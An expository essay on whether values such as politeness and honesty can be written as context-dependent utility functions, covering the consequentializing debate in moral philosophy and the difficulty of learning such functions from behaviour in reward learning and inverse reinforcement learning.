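We can turn Pauline's ranking into a short utility function. Let size(*x*) be 3 for a big fruit, 2 for a medium one and 1 for a small one, and let polite(*x*, *c*) be 1 if the choice is polite and 0 if not. Then

*U*(*x*, *c*) = size(*x*) + 3 × polite(*x*, *c*).

A small apple that is not the last scores 4, and a big banana that is the last scores 3. For William, the politeness term drops out when there is chocolate in the basket. A defender of utility functions can point out that Pauline's function is still a utility function that depends on context, even though it is short, predicts what she will do with mangoes, and would be refuted if she took the banana. The same conversion works for any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many bundles.

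A utility function with restricted inputs tells us more than the restrictions alone do. Knowing that Pauline cares about size and politeness does not tell us whether she will take the small apple or the big banana. For that we need her ranking, which the utility function represents. Critics can reply that the function has no content until someone decides that size and politeness matter and the day of the week doesn't, but they overstate their case if they conclude that all its content comes from that decision. They have a stronger case about the numbers, since the ranking alone gives the same predictions until Pauline has to choose between gambles.

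Only some of the restrictions are themselves thick. Broome's rule requires an evaluative judgment, but Dietrich and List's model requires only a hypothesis about what moves a person. A cruel guest also has a reasons structure, perhaps with other people's embarrassment among the properties he cares about, and a psychologist could discover this without approving of it. For the same reason, the model would not satisfy Edelman and colleagues, who want a representation of values to exclude some candidates.

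Dietrich and List's definition of "polite" isn't thick either, because anyone who can count fruit can apply it. But it gives the wrong answer when a host insists that Pauline take the last apple and would be hurt if she refused. A modeller can add a property for insistent hosts, and another for hosts who insist only out of politeness and hope she will decline. The defender regards these as two more inputs to the function, while the critic objects that the modeller knew which inputs to add only because he already understood politeness.

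## Whether giving the same verdicts is enough

Suppose the modeller adds an input for every kind of host, so that the function agrees with a polite person about every possible dinner. Does the function then represent politeness, or does it only list the polite acts? Moral philosophers have debated this question in the most detail, though about whole moral theories rather than single values. Their debate is about consequentializing, which means rewriting a moral theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome while keeping its verdicts on which acts are right and wrong.

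According to act-consequentialism, an act is permissible if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by their balance of pleasure over pain. It permits killing an innocent person if that produces a slightly better balance, which few people can accept. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, act-consequentialists don't have to use Bentham's ranking. Someone who likes the idea of bringing about the best outcome, but not Bentham's verdicts, can look for a different ranking.

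### A ban on lying, rewritten

In *Structures of normative theories*, Dreier (1993) counts whatever features of an act a theory treats as morally relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, a broken promise outweighs everything else. This method relies on a broad idea of an outcome as everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, which includes the act itself.

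In *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, Sachs (2008) reports Douglas Portmore's 2007 claim that every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives exactly the same verdicts in every possible world. These verdicts include which acts are permissible and which go beyond the call of duty.

Consider an absolute ban on lying. A journalist asks Ana whether her firm is in trouble, which it is. If Ana lies, the journalist will drop the story. If she tells the truth, the journalist will question three of her colleagues, who will each tell one lie. The journalist will also come back tomorrow, and Ana knows that she will then panic and tell two lies herself.

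| What the ranking counts | If Ana lies now | If Ana tells the truth now |
|---|---|---|
| Lies by anyone | 1 | 5 |
| Ana's lies, now or later | 1 | 2 |
| Ana's lies now | 1 | 0 |

The ban forbids Ana to lie now, whatever happens afterwards. If lying now would prevent her from telling more lies later, a ranking that minimizes everyone's lies would favor lying. So would a ranking relative to the agent, in which Ana counts only her own lies. To give the same verdict as the ban, the ranking must also be relative to the time of the choice.

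We can write this as a context-conditioned utility. Let the context *c* specify who is choosing and when, and let lie(*x*, *c*) be 1 if that person lies at that time under option *x*, and 0 if not. Let *g*(*x*) measure everything else that matters about the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

*U*(*x*, *c*) = *g*(*x*) − 2 × lie(*x*, *c*)

gives every truthful option at least 0 and every lie at most −1, so Ana tells the truth. Her colleagues can use the same formula, each with their own *c*. As with other absolute priorities, the formula breaks down once Ana has to weigh small risks of lying.

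A participant in the forum discussion *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* considered the dependence on time a real drawback, because Ana needs a new ranking of histories at every moment. Another participant replied that she could keep one ranking for life by giving minus infinity to any history in which she ever lies. That works for someone who can count on never lying. But Ana expects to lie tomorrow if she doesn't lie today, so both her options score minus infinity. The second participant accepted that the choice is then arbitrary, but the ban on lying still forbids her to lie now.

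### Where the ranking comes from

We rejected two of the rankings in the table because Ana would have to lie under them, and we already knew from the ban that she shouldn't. A more general version of the recipe, called the Footian Procedure after Philippa Foot, explicitly bases the ranking on the original theory's verdicts. It ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every available alternative the theory forbids. If the theory treats some acts as morally better than others, their outcomes rank higher by the same degree. The new theory always gives the same verdicts as the old one because the old one supplies the ranking. The construction with ones and zeros works the same way, but it uses a person's choices instead of a theory's verdicts.

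Suppose Ana considers answering, "Our order book has never been fuller", which is true but misleading. Whoever constructs the ranking has to decide whether the ban covers misleading truths before placing this outcome, and the recipe doesn't help them decide. Someone who objects to lying because it manipulates the listener can at least ask whether Ana's answer would manipulate the journalist.

Critics have therefore called consequentializing a hollow victory. Bentham could explain why a lie was wrong by pointing to the pain it caused, and anyone could look for the pain without first deciding whether the lie was wrong. A consequentialist who adjusts the ranking of outcomes to fit each counterexample can no longer explain wrongness in this way.

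### Theories that resist rewriting

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that even this permissive recipe has limits. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the permitted options are those that lead to the highest-ranked worlds. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

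- It permits the same options whoever is choosing.
- It always permits at least one option.
- If it permits *x* and forbids *y* in one choice, it forbids *y* in every choice where *x* is available.

Agent-relative theories, such as the ban on lying, violate the condition about who is choosing. The obvious fix is to rank pairs of a world and a person, as the formula for Ana does. Brown replies that if one such ranking fits a theory, many do. The ban determines how Ana should compare her own options, but not how a world seen from her position compares with one seen from a colleague's. He concludes that there is no single "good" that everyone ought to maximize. The same arbitrariness arose in comparing one context with another. It matters a great deal to someone who claims that honest people are all maximizing the same thing, but not to someone who only wants the right verdicts, since all these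 rankings forbid the same lies.

Theories that require people only to do well enough, rather than the best they can, violate the condition about *x* and *y*. Brown imagines a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative. If the options have totals of 100, 80 and 120, a person may choose 100 or 120 but not 80. If an option with 60 replaces the one with 120, 80 becomes permissible, although 100 is still available. A fixed ranking can't fit these verdicts, just as it couldn't fit the dinner guest's choices. Using a separate ranking for each menu can fit them, but Brown again objects that too many such rankings fit.

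Moral dilemmas are a more serious difficulty for utility functions. Suppose a theory absolutely forbids both lying and breaking promises, and Ana has promised a sick friend to tell his mother that he is well. She must either lie or break her promise, so whatever she does is wrong. But at least one of her options must have the highest score, so a rule of choosing the highest score always permits something. The general construction avoided this problem by assuming that a person always chooses at least one option. That assumption is safe for choices, but a moral theory may forbid every option. Leaving some options unranked against each other doesn't help either because, as Brown argues, a consequentialist has to permit an option if no alternative is better.

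Defenders have answered in two ways. Dreier holds that any theory with such dilemmas is implausible, so Portmore's claim doesn't have to cover it. Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, so that each option is wrong because another outranks it. No utility function can represent a circular ranking, so even if this rescues consequentializing, it does so by giving up the utility function. We could also score wrong acts −1 and permissible ones 0, and give both of Ana's options −1. That records the dilemma correctly, but Ana would then have to check whether an option's score is negative instead of looking for the highest score.

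Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and considers his result good news for consequentialists. If every theory were a form of consequentialism, people could call themselves consequentialists without committing to anything.

### Paying for coffee for the wrong reason

In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Paul Hurley argues that two familiar rivals to consequentialism, Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics, also resist rewriting. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a vicious gangster pays for his coffee. An honest customer pays too, because she owes the money. Both do what a just person would do. But Aristotle distinguished doing a just act from acting justly, which requires choosing the act for its own sake and from a settled character. Kant drew a similar distinction between a shopkeeper who deals honestly because it is good for business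 and one who does so from duty.

A consequentializer can rank outcomes only by what people do, or also by why they do it. If only actions count, the two payments rank equally, and the new theory fails to reproduce the verdict that only the customer acted justly. If reasons count too, the verdicts match, but the best outcome is now that someone does the right thing for the right reasons, and we still need Aristotle or Kant to tell us which reasons those are. Hurley concludes that the new theory is then just the original one restated.

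One might object that the extra verdict concerns the gangster's character, not his act. Hurley compares it to the difference between a lucky true belief and knowledge. A true belief inferred from false premises is flawed, and the same premises will lead to other mistakes. The gangster might pick a pocket to pay for his coffee, keep the extra if he gets too much change, or stop paying halfway through if he learns the surveillance camera is broken.

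These further acts weaken Hurley's case about verdicts, because a consequentializer can condemn each of them without mentioning motives. It is also debated whether Kant's basic verdicts depend on motives, and Hurley claims only that this is a plausible reading. His point about explanation is stronger. A utility function can easily take the gangster's motive as an input, but whoever assigns the scores must first know which motives count as just.

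### One theory in two notations?

Dreier argued in 2011 that a theory and its rewritten counterpart are notational variants of the same theory, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether one explains what the other leaves out.

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), S. Andrew Schroeder reports an example from Dreier. A follower of John Rawls thinks equality helps make an act right, but not that it makes the outcome good. A consequentialist thinks equality helps make the act right by making the outcome good. If both give equality the same weight in every choice, Dreier thinks they would soon realize they had nothing to argue about. Following Foot, Dreier adds that we have no idea of a good outcome that could be separate from our idea of what to choose.

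Schroeder finds the example plausible, and grants for the sake of argument that every plausible theory has a counterpart with the same verdicts. But he denies that good outcomes and right choices are always the same thing. Robert Nozick sketched a theory that tells people to maximize the happiness of all living beings, but never to sacrifice one human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and a gain for one being can make up for a loss to another, whereas the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has good reason to call happiness "good" and use another word for obeying the constraint.

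A single ranking can hide differences between wrong acts. In one of Schroeder's examples, a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would call this wrong but think it has a better result than respecting the parents' wishes. A ranking that reproduces the verdict has to place the vaccination below every permissible alternative. At best, it goes just below the least good of them, in the same place as giving slightly too little to charity. That position doesn't show that the doctor did more good than was allowed, while the donor did less than was required. Separate scores for happiness and the constraint would distinguish the two cases. Schroeder accepts that a theorist can recover the distinction from the two original orderings, but thinks people who work with the combined one are unlikely to look for it.

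People can also agree on a ranking and disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example of Frank Jackson's in which wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, dreadful things if you raise only the left, and acceptable things otherwise. You could raise both, but you know that if you raise the left you won't raise the right. Some philosophers conclude that you shouldn't raise your left arm, because the result would be dreadful, while others conclude that you should, because raising it is part of the best thing you could do. Dreier would have to show that these philosophers in fact rank the outcomes differently.

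Schroeder also points out that Dreier and Portmore can't both be right. Portmore recommends the rewritten theories because they combine common-sense verdicts with the attractive idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. If Dreier is right, the rewritten theory is the same as the original, so it can't be more attractive.

### Running the recipe in reverse

The same trick can turn a consequentialist theory into a non-consequentialist one. To make utilitarianism Kantian, we can keep Kant's principle that right acts show proper respect for humanity and assume that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximizes pleasure. Sachs's method for any set of verdicts is to write a list of dos and don'ts with one entry for each verdict. He concludes that consequentializing can work against consequentialists as well as for them. A non-consequentialist can also adopt the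 consequentialist's new ranking of outcomes and agree that it is always permissible to bring about the highest-ranked one, but still deny that this is what makes an act right.

A commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* similarly argued that someone who maximizes utility appears to follow one strict rule, which is to always choose the act with the most utility. Another replied that sorting acts into right and wrong loses information, since under a utility function one act can be twice as good as another. A bare list of dos and don'ts does lose this information, but a longer list could include how good or bad each act is.

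Honesty can be written as a utility function or as a list of rules, so the utility function is no better evidence that honest people are really maximizing than the list is that they are really following rules. According to Schroeder, Dreier accepts that the conversion works in both directions and prefers the consequentialist form for practical reasons.

Some of these grounds are reasonable. The philosopher Seth Lazar rewrites a theory of duties as a ranking of outcomes so that he can apply decision theory to it. A ban on lying doesn't by itself settle whether Ana may repeat a rumour that is 90% likely to be true, but she can calculate an answer if she knows how bad a false statement would be compared with staying silent. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele have also modelled duties and virtues this way, and they acknowledge that their models either misrepresent people's justifications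 or obscure them. None of these four philosophers claims that the ranking explains why lying is wrong.

Schroeder thinks Lazar's limited use of the method is promising but warns that a notation affects what people notice. His example is cost-effectiveness analysis in health economics, which in its simplest form adds up the health a policy produces and ignores who receives it. Economists know how to include a concern for fair distribution, but rarely do. In 1996, Christopher Murray considered adding one to the disability-adjusted life year, a widely used measure of health. He cited much evidence that most people care about distribution, but left the concern out because the evidence as a whole was conflicting. The simplest version was the default, so anyone who wanted to change it had to build a consensus first. Schroeder believes such defaults have probably made health policy less sensitive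 to distribution. He doesn't measure the effect, so the harm is plausible but not demonstrated.

### Can a ranking explain the verdicts?

Portmore proposes the Coherentist Procedure, which assumes that one act is morally better than another if and only if its outcome ranks higher. We then adjust our judgments about acts and outcomes until they fit together, instead of copying verdicts into a ranking.

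This works only if we can judge outcomes without first judging acts. Portmore takes a ranking of outcomes to express what a person ought to prefer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which what one person ought to prefer differs from what another ought to do. Suppose my child is in a group of people who are drowning, and a stranger can save either that group or a slightly larger one. I may think that the stranger ought to save the larger group, but that I ought to prefer that he save my child's. So in judging what I ought to prefer, I am not just restating my judgment about what he ought to do.

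With judgments like these, a defender can give a reason for the odd ranking that Ana needed. People bear a special responsibility for what they do themselves, so Ana ought to prefer her colleagues' lies to her own. Even opponents of consequentialism can accept this point about responsibility, but it explains only half of the ranking. The ban also forbids Ana to lie today to prevent herself from telling two lies tomorrow, and her special responsibility doesn't explain this because she is responsible for the lies on both days. Philosophers still dispute whether consequentialists can explain prohibitions of this kind.

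With this method, we may have to give up part of the ban if we are more confident about what Ana ought to prefer than about the ban. So a defender can use the Footian Procedure, which guarantees the original verdicts where it works but derives the ranking from them. The alternative is the Coherentist Procedure, which gives the ranking some independent support but may change the verdicts.

Critics also think that this kind of explanation gets the order backwards. W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, it is because breaking a promise is wrong. More recently, Christopher Howard considered a case in which the mafia orders a person to kill one stranger and will kill five others if the person refuses. He objects that a consequentializer has to say that killing the one is wrong because of a self-indulgent preference for clean hands, when the real explanation is the victim's value. A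 good reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the explanation can have several steps. The victim's value may explain why the person ought to prefer not to kill, and that preference may explain why killing is wrong. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but the explanation now starts from the respect we owe to people, and the ranking is only an intermediate step.

The starting point matters even when two theories agree about every act. The encyclopedia describes two people who both believe that we should always maximize pleasure, one because God is perfectly good and wills it, and the other because the outcome with the most pleasure is best. If the first became convinced that God was cruel and willed us to torture children, she would have to conclude that torture was right, while the second would have no reason to change her mind.

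Suppose two people condemn all lies, one because she believes that every lie damages trust and the other because he thinks lying is disrespectful. Someone then persuades them both that a comforting lie to a dying man, which nobody will ever discover, damages no trust. That gives her, but not him, a reason to permit the lie. Before the conversation, a utility function *U*(*x*, *c*) that gave every lie a low score fitted them equally well. It was enough to predict what each of them would condemn that day, but not whose verdict an argument about trust could change.

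## Whether a context-conditioned utility can be learned from examples

Someone who already knows what politeness requires can write a function to match it, but a newcomer to the house, human or machine, has to find the right *U*(*x*, *c*) among all the functions that fit the behaviour they have seen at dinner.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose we describe every context by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether only one apple is left, whether the host is watching and whether it is raining. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible contexts. In each context, taking an apple is either acceptable or not. We can write this verdict as a utility of 1 or −1 for taking it, with 0 for declining. If any pattern of verdicts is possible, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible utility functions.

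Now suppose the newcomer learns the correct verdict in 100 different contexts. Each verdict eliminates half of the remaining functions, which leaves 2⁹²⁴, or about 10²⁷⁸. In any context the newcomer has not seen, half of these functions give 1 for taking an apple and the other half give −1, so the 100 examples don't help the newcomer predict the verdict there. Even after 1,023 examples, two functions remain, and they give opposite values in the only context left.

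If the verdict can depend on at most one feature, there are only 22 candidates. Two give the same verdict in every context, and each of the ten features adds two more, one that allows taking an apple only when the feature is present and one that allows it only when the feature is absent. Suppose the newcomer sees ten contexts drawn at random. The exact opposite of the correct function fails on the first example. Each of the other 20 wrong candidates agrees with the correct one half the time, so it fits all ten examples with probability 1/1,024. On average, 20/1,024, or about 0.02, wrong candidates fit all ten. After ten dinners, the newcomer has therefore almost certainly found the right function and can apply it in more than 1,000 contexts they have never seen.

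All 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions are utility functions, including the 22 candidates, so the utility form contributed nothing to learning. The restriction to one feature made learning possible. Machine-learning researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias, because it leads a learner to prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. A bias can also be a matter of degree, as when a learner favours simpler functions without ruling out complicated ones.

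A restriction can also exclude the correct rule. Suppose the last apple is off limits unless the host insists. This rule depends on two features, so it is not among the 22 candidates. A newcomer who has never seen a host insist will settle on "never take the last apple" and have no reason to doubt it. Allowing two features raises the number of candidates to 472, but thirty random examples still leave fewer than 0.1 wrong candidates on average. A looser restriction therefore requires only a few more examples, as long as it still excludes nearly all possible rules.

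### The last pear and the refilled buffet

Real dinners are not random samples. Suppose the newcomer has watched twenty of them, each with one or two apples in the bowl, and polite guests left the last apple every time. The newcomer then comes across a single pear left in the bowl and, separately, a single slice of cake left at a hotel buffet where the staff are about to bring more.

| What the newcomer has learned | Apples | Last pear | Last slice at the buffet |
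|---|---|---|---|
| A separate set of utilities for each menu | Correct | No guidance | No guidance |
| "Never take the last one" | Correct | Declines, correctly | Declines, needlessly |
| "Leave enough for others" | Correct | Declines, correctly | Takes it, correctly |

The menu-indexed utilities are lists for bowls of apples, and the twenty dinners don't determine what a list for pears should contain. The rule "never take the last one" extends to pears, but it would stop the newcomer from taking the last slice of cake even when nobody else needs it. The rule "leave enough for others" gives the right result in both cases because it is closer to the reason for leaving the apple.

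The newcomer could still guess the wrong reason. In some households nobody touches the last dumpling even when everyone is full, because an empty plate would suggest that the host had served too little. "Never take the last one" predicts this behavior, but "leave enough for others" doesn't. Both rules fit what the newcomer saw with the apples at all twenty dinners, so those examples don't show which is right. A defender can write either rule as a short utility function. Similarly, Dietrich and List's model could predict what a guest will do at the buffet only if its list of properties included something about whether others will go without.

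De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. People care about far more than their behavior ever reveals. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Data about other people can fill some of the gaps, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard. But he expects this to work badly for very personal situations and events that have never happened before.

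He proposes inferring values from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because it would threaten his health. In general, the value *V* of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value *r*(*o*) plus its expected impact on other things the person cares about:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σᵢ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

The impact of *o* on *x*ᵢ is the expected value from *x*ᵢ if *o* happens, minus the expected value from *x*ᵢ if it doesn't.

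Suppose a guest assigns a value of 1 to enjoying a piece of food and −5 to someone else going without, and there is a 60% chance that someone else wants the last apple. Taking it has an expected impact on others of 0.6 × (−5) = −3, so its total value is 1 − 3 = −2. Taking the last pear also comes to −2 if someone else is just as likely to want it. At the buffet nobody will go without, so taking the slice is worth 1. An AI system that had only seen examples with apples could predict all three choices if it knew the guest's concern for others and what the guest believed.

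The result is still a utility function, as de Font-Reaulx accepts. He objects to representing values by the final numbers alone, because they don't record which values depend on which. We might learn from the numbers that a woman values both being vaccinated against flu and not having flu, but we could not tell that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she turned out to be immune.

His method works best for means and ends. It still needs the intrinsic values as a starting point, and thick values may also be related in other ways. Edelman and colleagues give the example of bowing in greeting, which in some places is itself the act of showing respect. A system that looked only at a bow's effects could miss this and might conclude that a more efficient way of producing them would do just as well.

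### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

The newcomer in these examples learns which acts are correct, but an AI system often has only people's behaviour to learn from, and people don't always act on their values. The usual approach, inverse reinforcement learning, is to look for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

This difficulty already arose with the shopper who bought ten apples and two oranges, because a function that rewards only that exact sequence of purchases also fits the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such a function "degenerate". They note that the data are ambiguous even when rewards are assigned to single steps, and that the ambiguity grows when a utility function can score whole histories.

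Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out degenerate functions when people may be irrational. They separate a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person's behaviour, a policy π, if *p*(*R*) = π.

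Any reward function *R* fits a person's behavior if it is paired with a planner that ignores *R* and produces the policy π whatever the person wants. So even an observer who knew what a guest would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann then ask which explanations are simplest, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both *p* and *R*. Three degenerate explanations do very well:

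| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about a polite guest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | The guest wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the most rewarding action at each step | 1 for whatever the guest does, 0 otherwise | The guest wants to do exactly what he does |
| Takes the least rewarding action at each step | −1 for whatever the guest does, 0 otherwise | The guest hates everything he does and always defeats himself |

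The reward function in the middle row is the construction with ones and zeros again. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation that fits has to contain. A sensible explanation needs more, because if the guest wants to be considerate but sometimes takes the last apple when tired, the program must also specify which of his actions were mistakes. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one that reverses every reward and has the planner aim for the least reward, since both programs produce the same behaviour and are about the same length.

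The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the proofs cover only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that sensible explanations are longer. They support this by pointing out how much people's judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions.

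The result is not a problem for a system that only has to predict or imitate the guest, because all the explanations imply the same behaviour. But a system that has to do better than the guest would, for example by reminding him of his manners when he is tired, has to identify which of his actions were mistakes.

In the worst case, ignorance of the reward function can lead to large losses. Suppose a helper must serve a guest one of two dishes, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to the guest. The largest possible loss is 2, from serving a dish worth −1 instead of one worth 1. If the dishes have those values and a helper who knows nothing about them tosses a coin, the expected loss is still 1. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, shows that no strategy can guarantee an expected loss below half the largest possible loss.

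Yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A system built on this assumption would give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer, and would have little reason to conclude that a guest always acts against his own wants. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and found it extremely difficult to apply. If the approach can be made to work, it will support their conclusion that observation alone isn't enough, because the assumption that people are roughly rational comes from outside the data.

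### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows how people make mistakes and has unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity several kinds of data leave, and which uses of a reward function it doesn't affect. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so a system that only needs the best policy doesn't have to know the scale of the rewards.

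They found that mistakes can be informative. In the standard model of noisy choice, with *β* set to 1, a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time if their utilities differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. With enough repetitions, the rate of mistakes shows how much better one option is. A person who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of their preferences, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, as with the guest in the dark room. But this method depends heavily on people making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes.

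Their result about moving to a new environment bears most directly on context. Suppose the newcomer learns manners in a house where taking the last apple upsets someone half the time. Declining always scores 0. Here are two reward functions for taking the apple:

| Reward function | Nobody is upset | Someone is upset | Average in this house | Average where only 10% of people mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
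| Considerate | 1 | −3 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Perverse | −5 | 3 | −1 | −4.2 |

In the first house, both functions score declining above taking by the same margin, so no number of observed choices between the two can distinguish the functions. In a more relaxed house, the considerate function scores taking the apple higher, while the perverse one still scores leaving it higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function that fits the first perfectly can give that action any average reward in the second. They add that if the new environment contains very different situations, the learned rewards there will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

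This theorem applies to rewards that depend on what happens after an action, and to data such as observed policies. Other data can narrow down the function further. For example, asking the guest to compare an evening when someone was upset with one when nobody was would distinguish the two functions in the table. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining sources with different ambiguities leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, and they suggest collecting data from several environments. The newcomer should therefore visit several houses and ask questions as well as watch.

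Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider what to do when several reward functions fit the data. They say that most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as correct. They propose instead choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit.

At the buffet, the newcomer may not know whether the rule is "leave enough for others" or "never take the last one". Suppose the cake adds 1 to utility and breaking a rule subtracts 4. If the newcomer takes the slice and the stricter rule is correct, the result is −3, which is 3 worse than declining. If the newcomer declines and the looser rule is correct, the loss is 1. Declining therefore has the smaller worst-case loss, and a careful visitor in an unfamiliar house behaves the same way. If the smallest worst-case loss is still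 too large, the learner has to collect more data.

This is a sensible way to act under ambiguity, but it also depends on the newcomer having narrowed the possibilities to two rules. If every function that fitted the apple examples had remained possible, declining the cake might have been a terrible insult, and the worst case would have been equally bad whether or not the newcomer declined. Lazzati and Metelli developed their algorithm for a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another, and tested it only in a small illustrative experiment.

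### Which questions to ask

A learner that can ask questions needs fewer of them if it chooses them well. With 22 candidate functions, ten random contexts nearly always identify the right one, but five well-chosen contexts always do. Five yes-or-no answers can form 32 patterns, and we can choose the contexts so that each candidate produces a different pattern. However, we need the list of candidates to choose them.

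Edelman and colleagues think that, in research on people's preferences, choosing which comparisons to ask about already requires a theory of what values are. In their view, skilled researchers design the questions using their own understanding of values, and so "smuggle in" the thick concepts that their models leave out. The questions may also favour some values over others, for instance by covering what individuals consume but not what a community shares.

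Suppose a questionnaire about table manners varies the kind of fruit and how hungry the guest is, but never mentions the other guests. However many people answer it, their answers won't show that they leave the last apple for someone else. A utility function may still fit those answers perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that the questionnaire covered everything that matters.

A defender can reply that an algorithm can choose the questions without understanding manners. It keeps a list of the utility functions that still fit the examples and picks the context in which they disagree most. This works if the list includes functions that depend on the right features. If none depends on whether others are hungry, each will treat two dinners the same when they differ only in that respect, and the algorithm will never test whether hunger matters.

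Edelman and colleagues are right that preference data always reflect someone's ideas about what might matter, but that doesn't mean the researcher needs a theory of what deserves to count as a value. The researcher could also draw useful questions from a long list of things known to influence people, good and bad, and could even ask an open question such as "Why did you leave the apple?" and add whatever people mention to the list. The answers would probably include many words like "rude" and "greedy", and the researcher would then have to decide whether to treat those words as features or try to replace them with neutral ones.

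### Can a learner go on to new cases without the point?

Philosophers have argued about whether such a replacement is possible, often to challenge non-cognitivism, the view that value judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists claim that we can separate a thick concept into a description and an evaluation. If they are right, an outsider could learn the descriptive part of "courageous" and apply the word correctly without caring what is good about courage.

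John McDowell challenged this in a 1981 paper, in a passage that Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*. McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ in courage unless they also differ in some neutral respect. But he argued that however many courageous acts we list, there may be no neutral way to group just those acts together. Someone who had only neutral descriptions would then be unable "to go on to new cases", because understanding why the acts belong together may require understanding courage itself. Simon Blackburn named this idea "shapelessness", meaning that courageous acts form a recognizable group from an evaluative point of view but not from a neutral one.

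McDowell's position allows that any contextual value can be written as a utility function. If the neutral facts determine whether an act is courageous, then some *U*(*x*, *c*) with only neutral inputs gives the right verdict on every act. He would deny only that a learner could find that function by looking for what the neutral descriptions of courageous acts have in common.

The ten features can illustrate how much learning depends on the vocabulary. Suppose taking an apple is acceptable only when an odd number of the features are present. Any function that uses nine or fewer of them will be right in exactly half of the 1,024 contexts, no better than guessing. But if we add an eleventh feature, "an odd number of the others are present", the verdict depends on that feature alone, and a few examples are enough to learn it. McDowell's claim is stronger, because oddness has a neutral definition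 and he thinks courage may not have one. Still, a learner who already has the concept "courageous" has something like the eleventh feature, while one who sees only neutral features may search for a rule for a very long time.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend the opposite view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how descriptive information changes our moral judgments. We think someone was wrong to break a promise, but change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life. If we then learn that many more lives were lost as a result, we return to our original judgment. They can therefore accept that breaking a promise counts differently in different contexts. But people learn words like "right" from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, they argue, people would have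 nothing to learn from those cases.

This argument belongs to a wider dispute about moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes one of the more cautious versions of particularism, on which some moral principles may exist but good moral judgment doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of them. Generalists think it does. A particularist who also accepts shapelessness has to explain how anyone learns to judge well.

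One explanation is that the learner picks up an evaluative pattern. A child who has been told that grabbing, interrupting and jumping a queue are all rude may notice that each shows too little regard for other people, and then recognize a new kind of rudeness without any neutral definition. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue more generally from the principle that a word applies to things because of how those things are. Tsu (2013) concluded in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that this argument gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness.

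McDowell's side also lacks firm support, since Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that values may be shapeless for all we know. Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not unique to values. Pains in very different creatures may have nothing in common that we could state without psychological words, yet people learn to use the word "pain". So even if no neutral description captures rudeness, that alone doesn't make rudeness harder to learn than many ordinary concepts.

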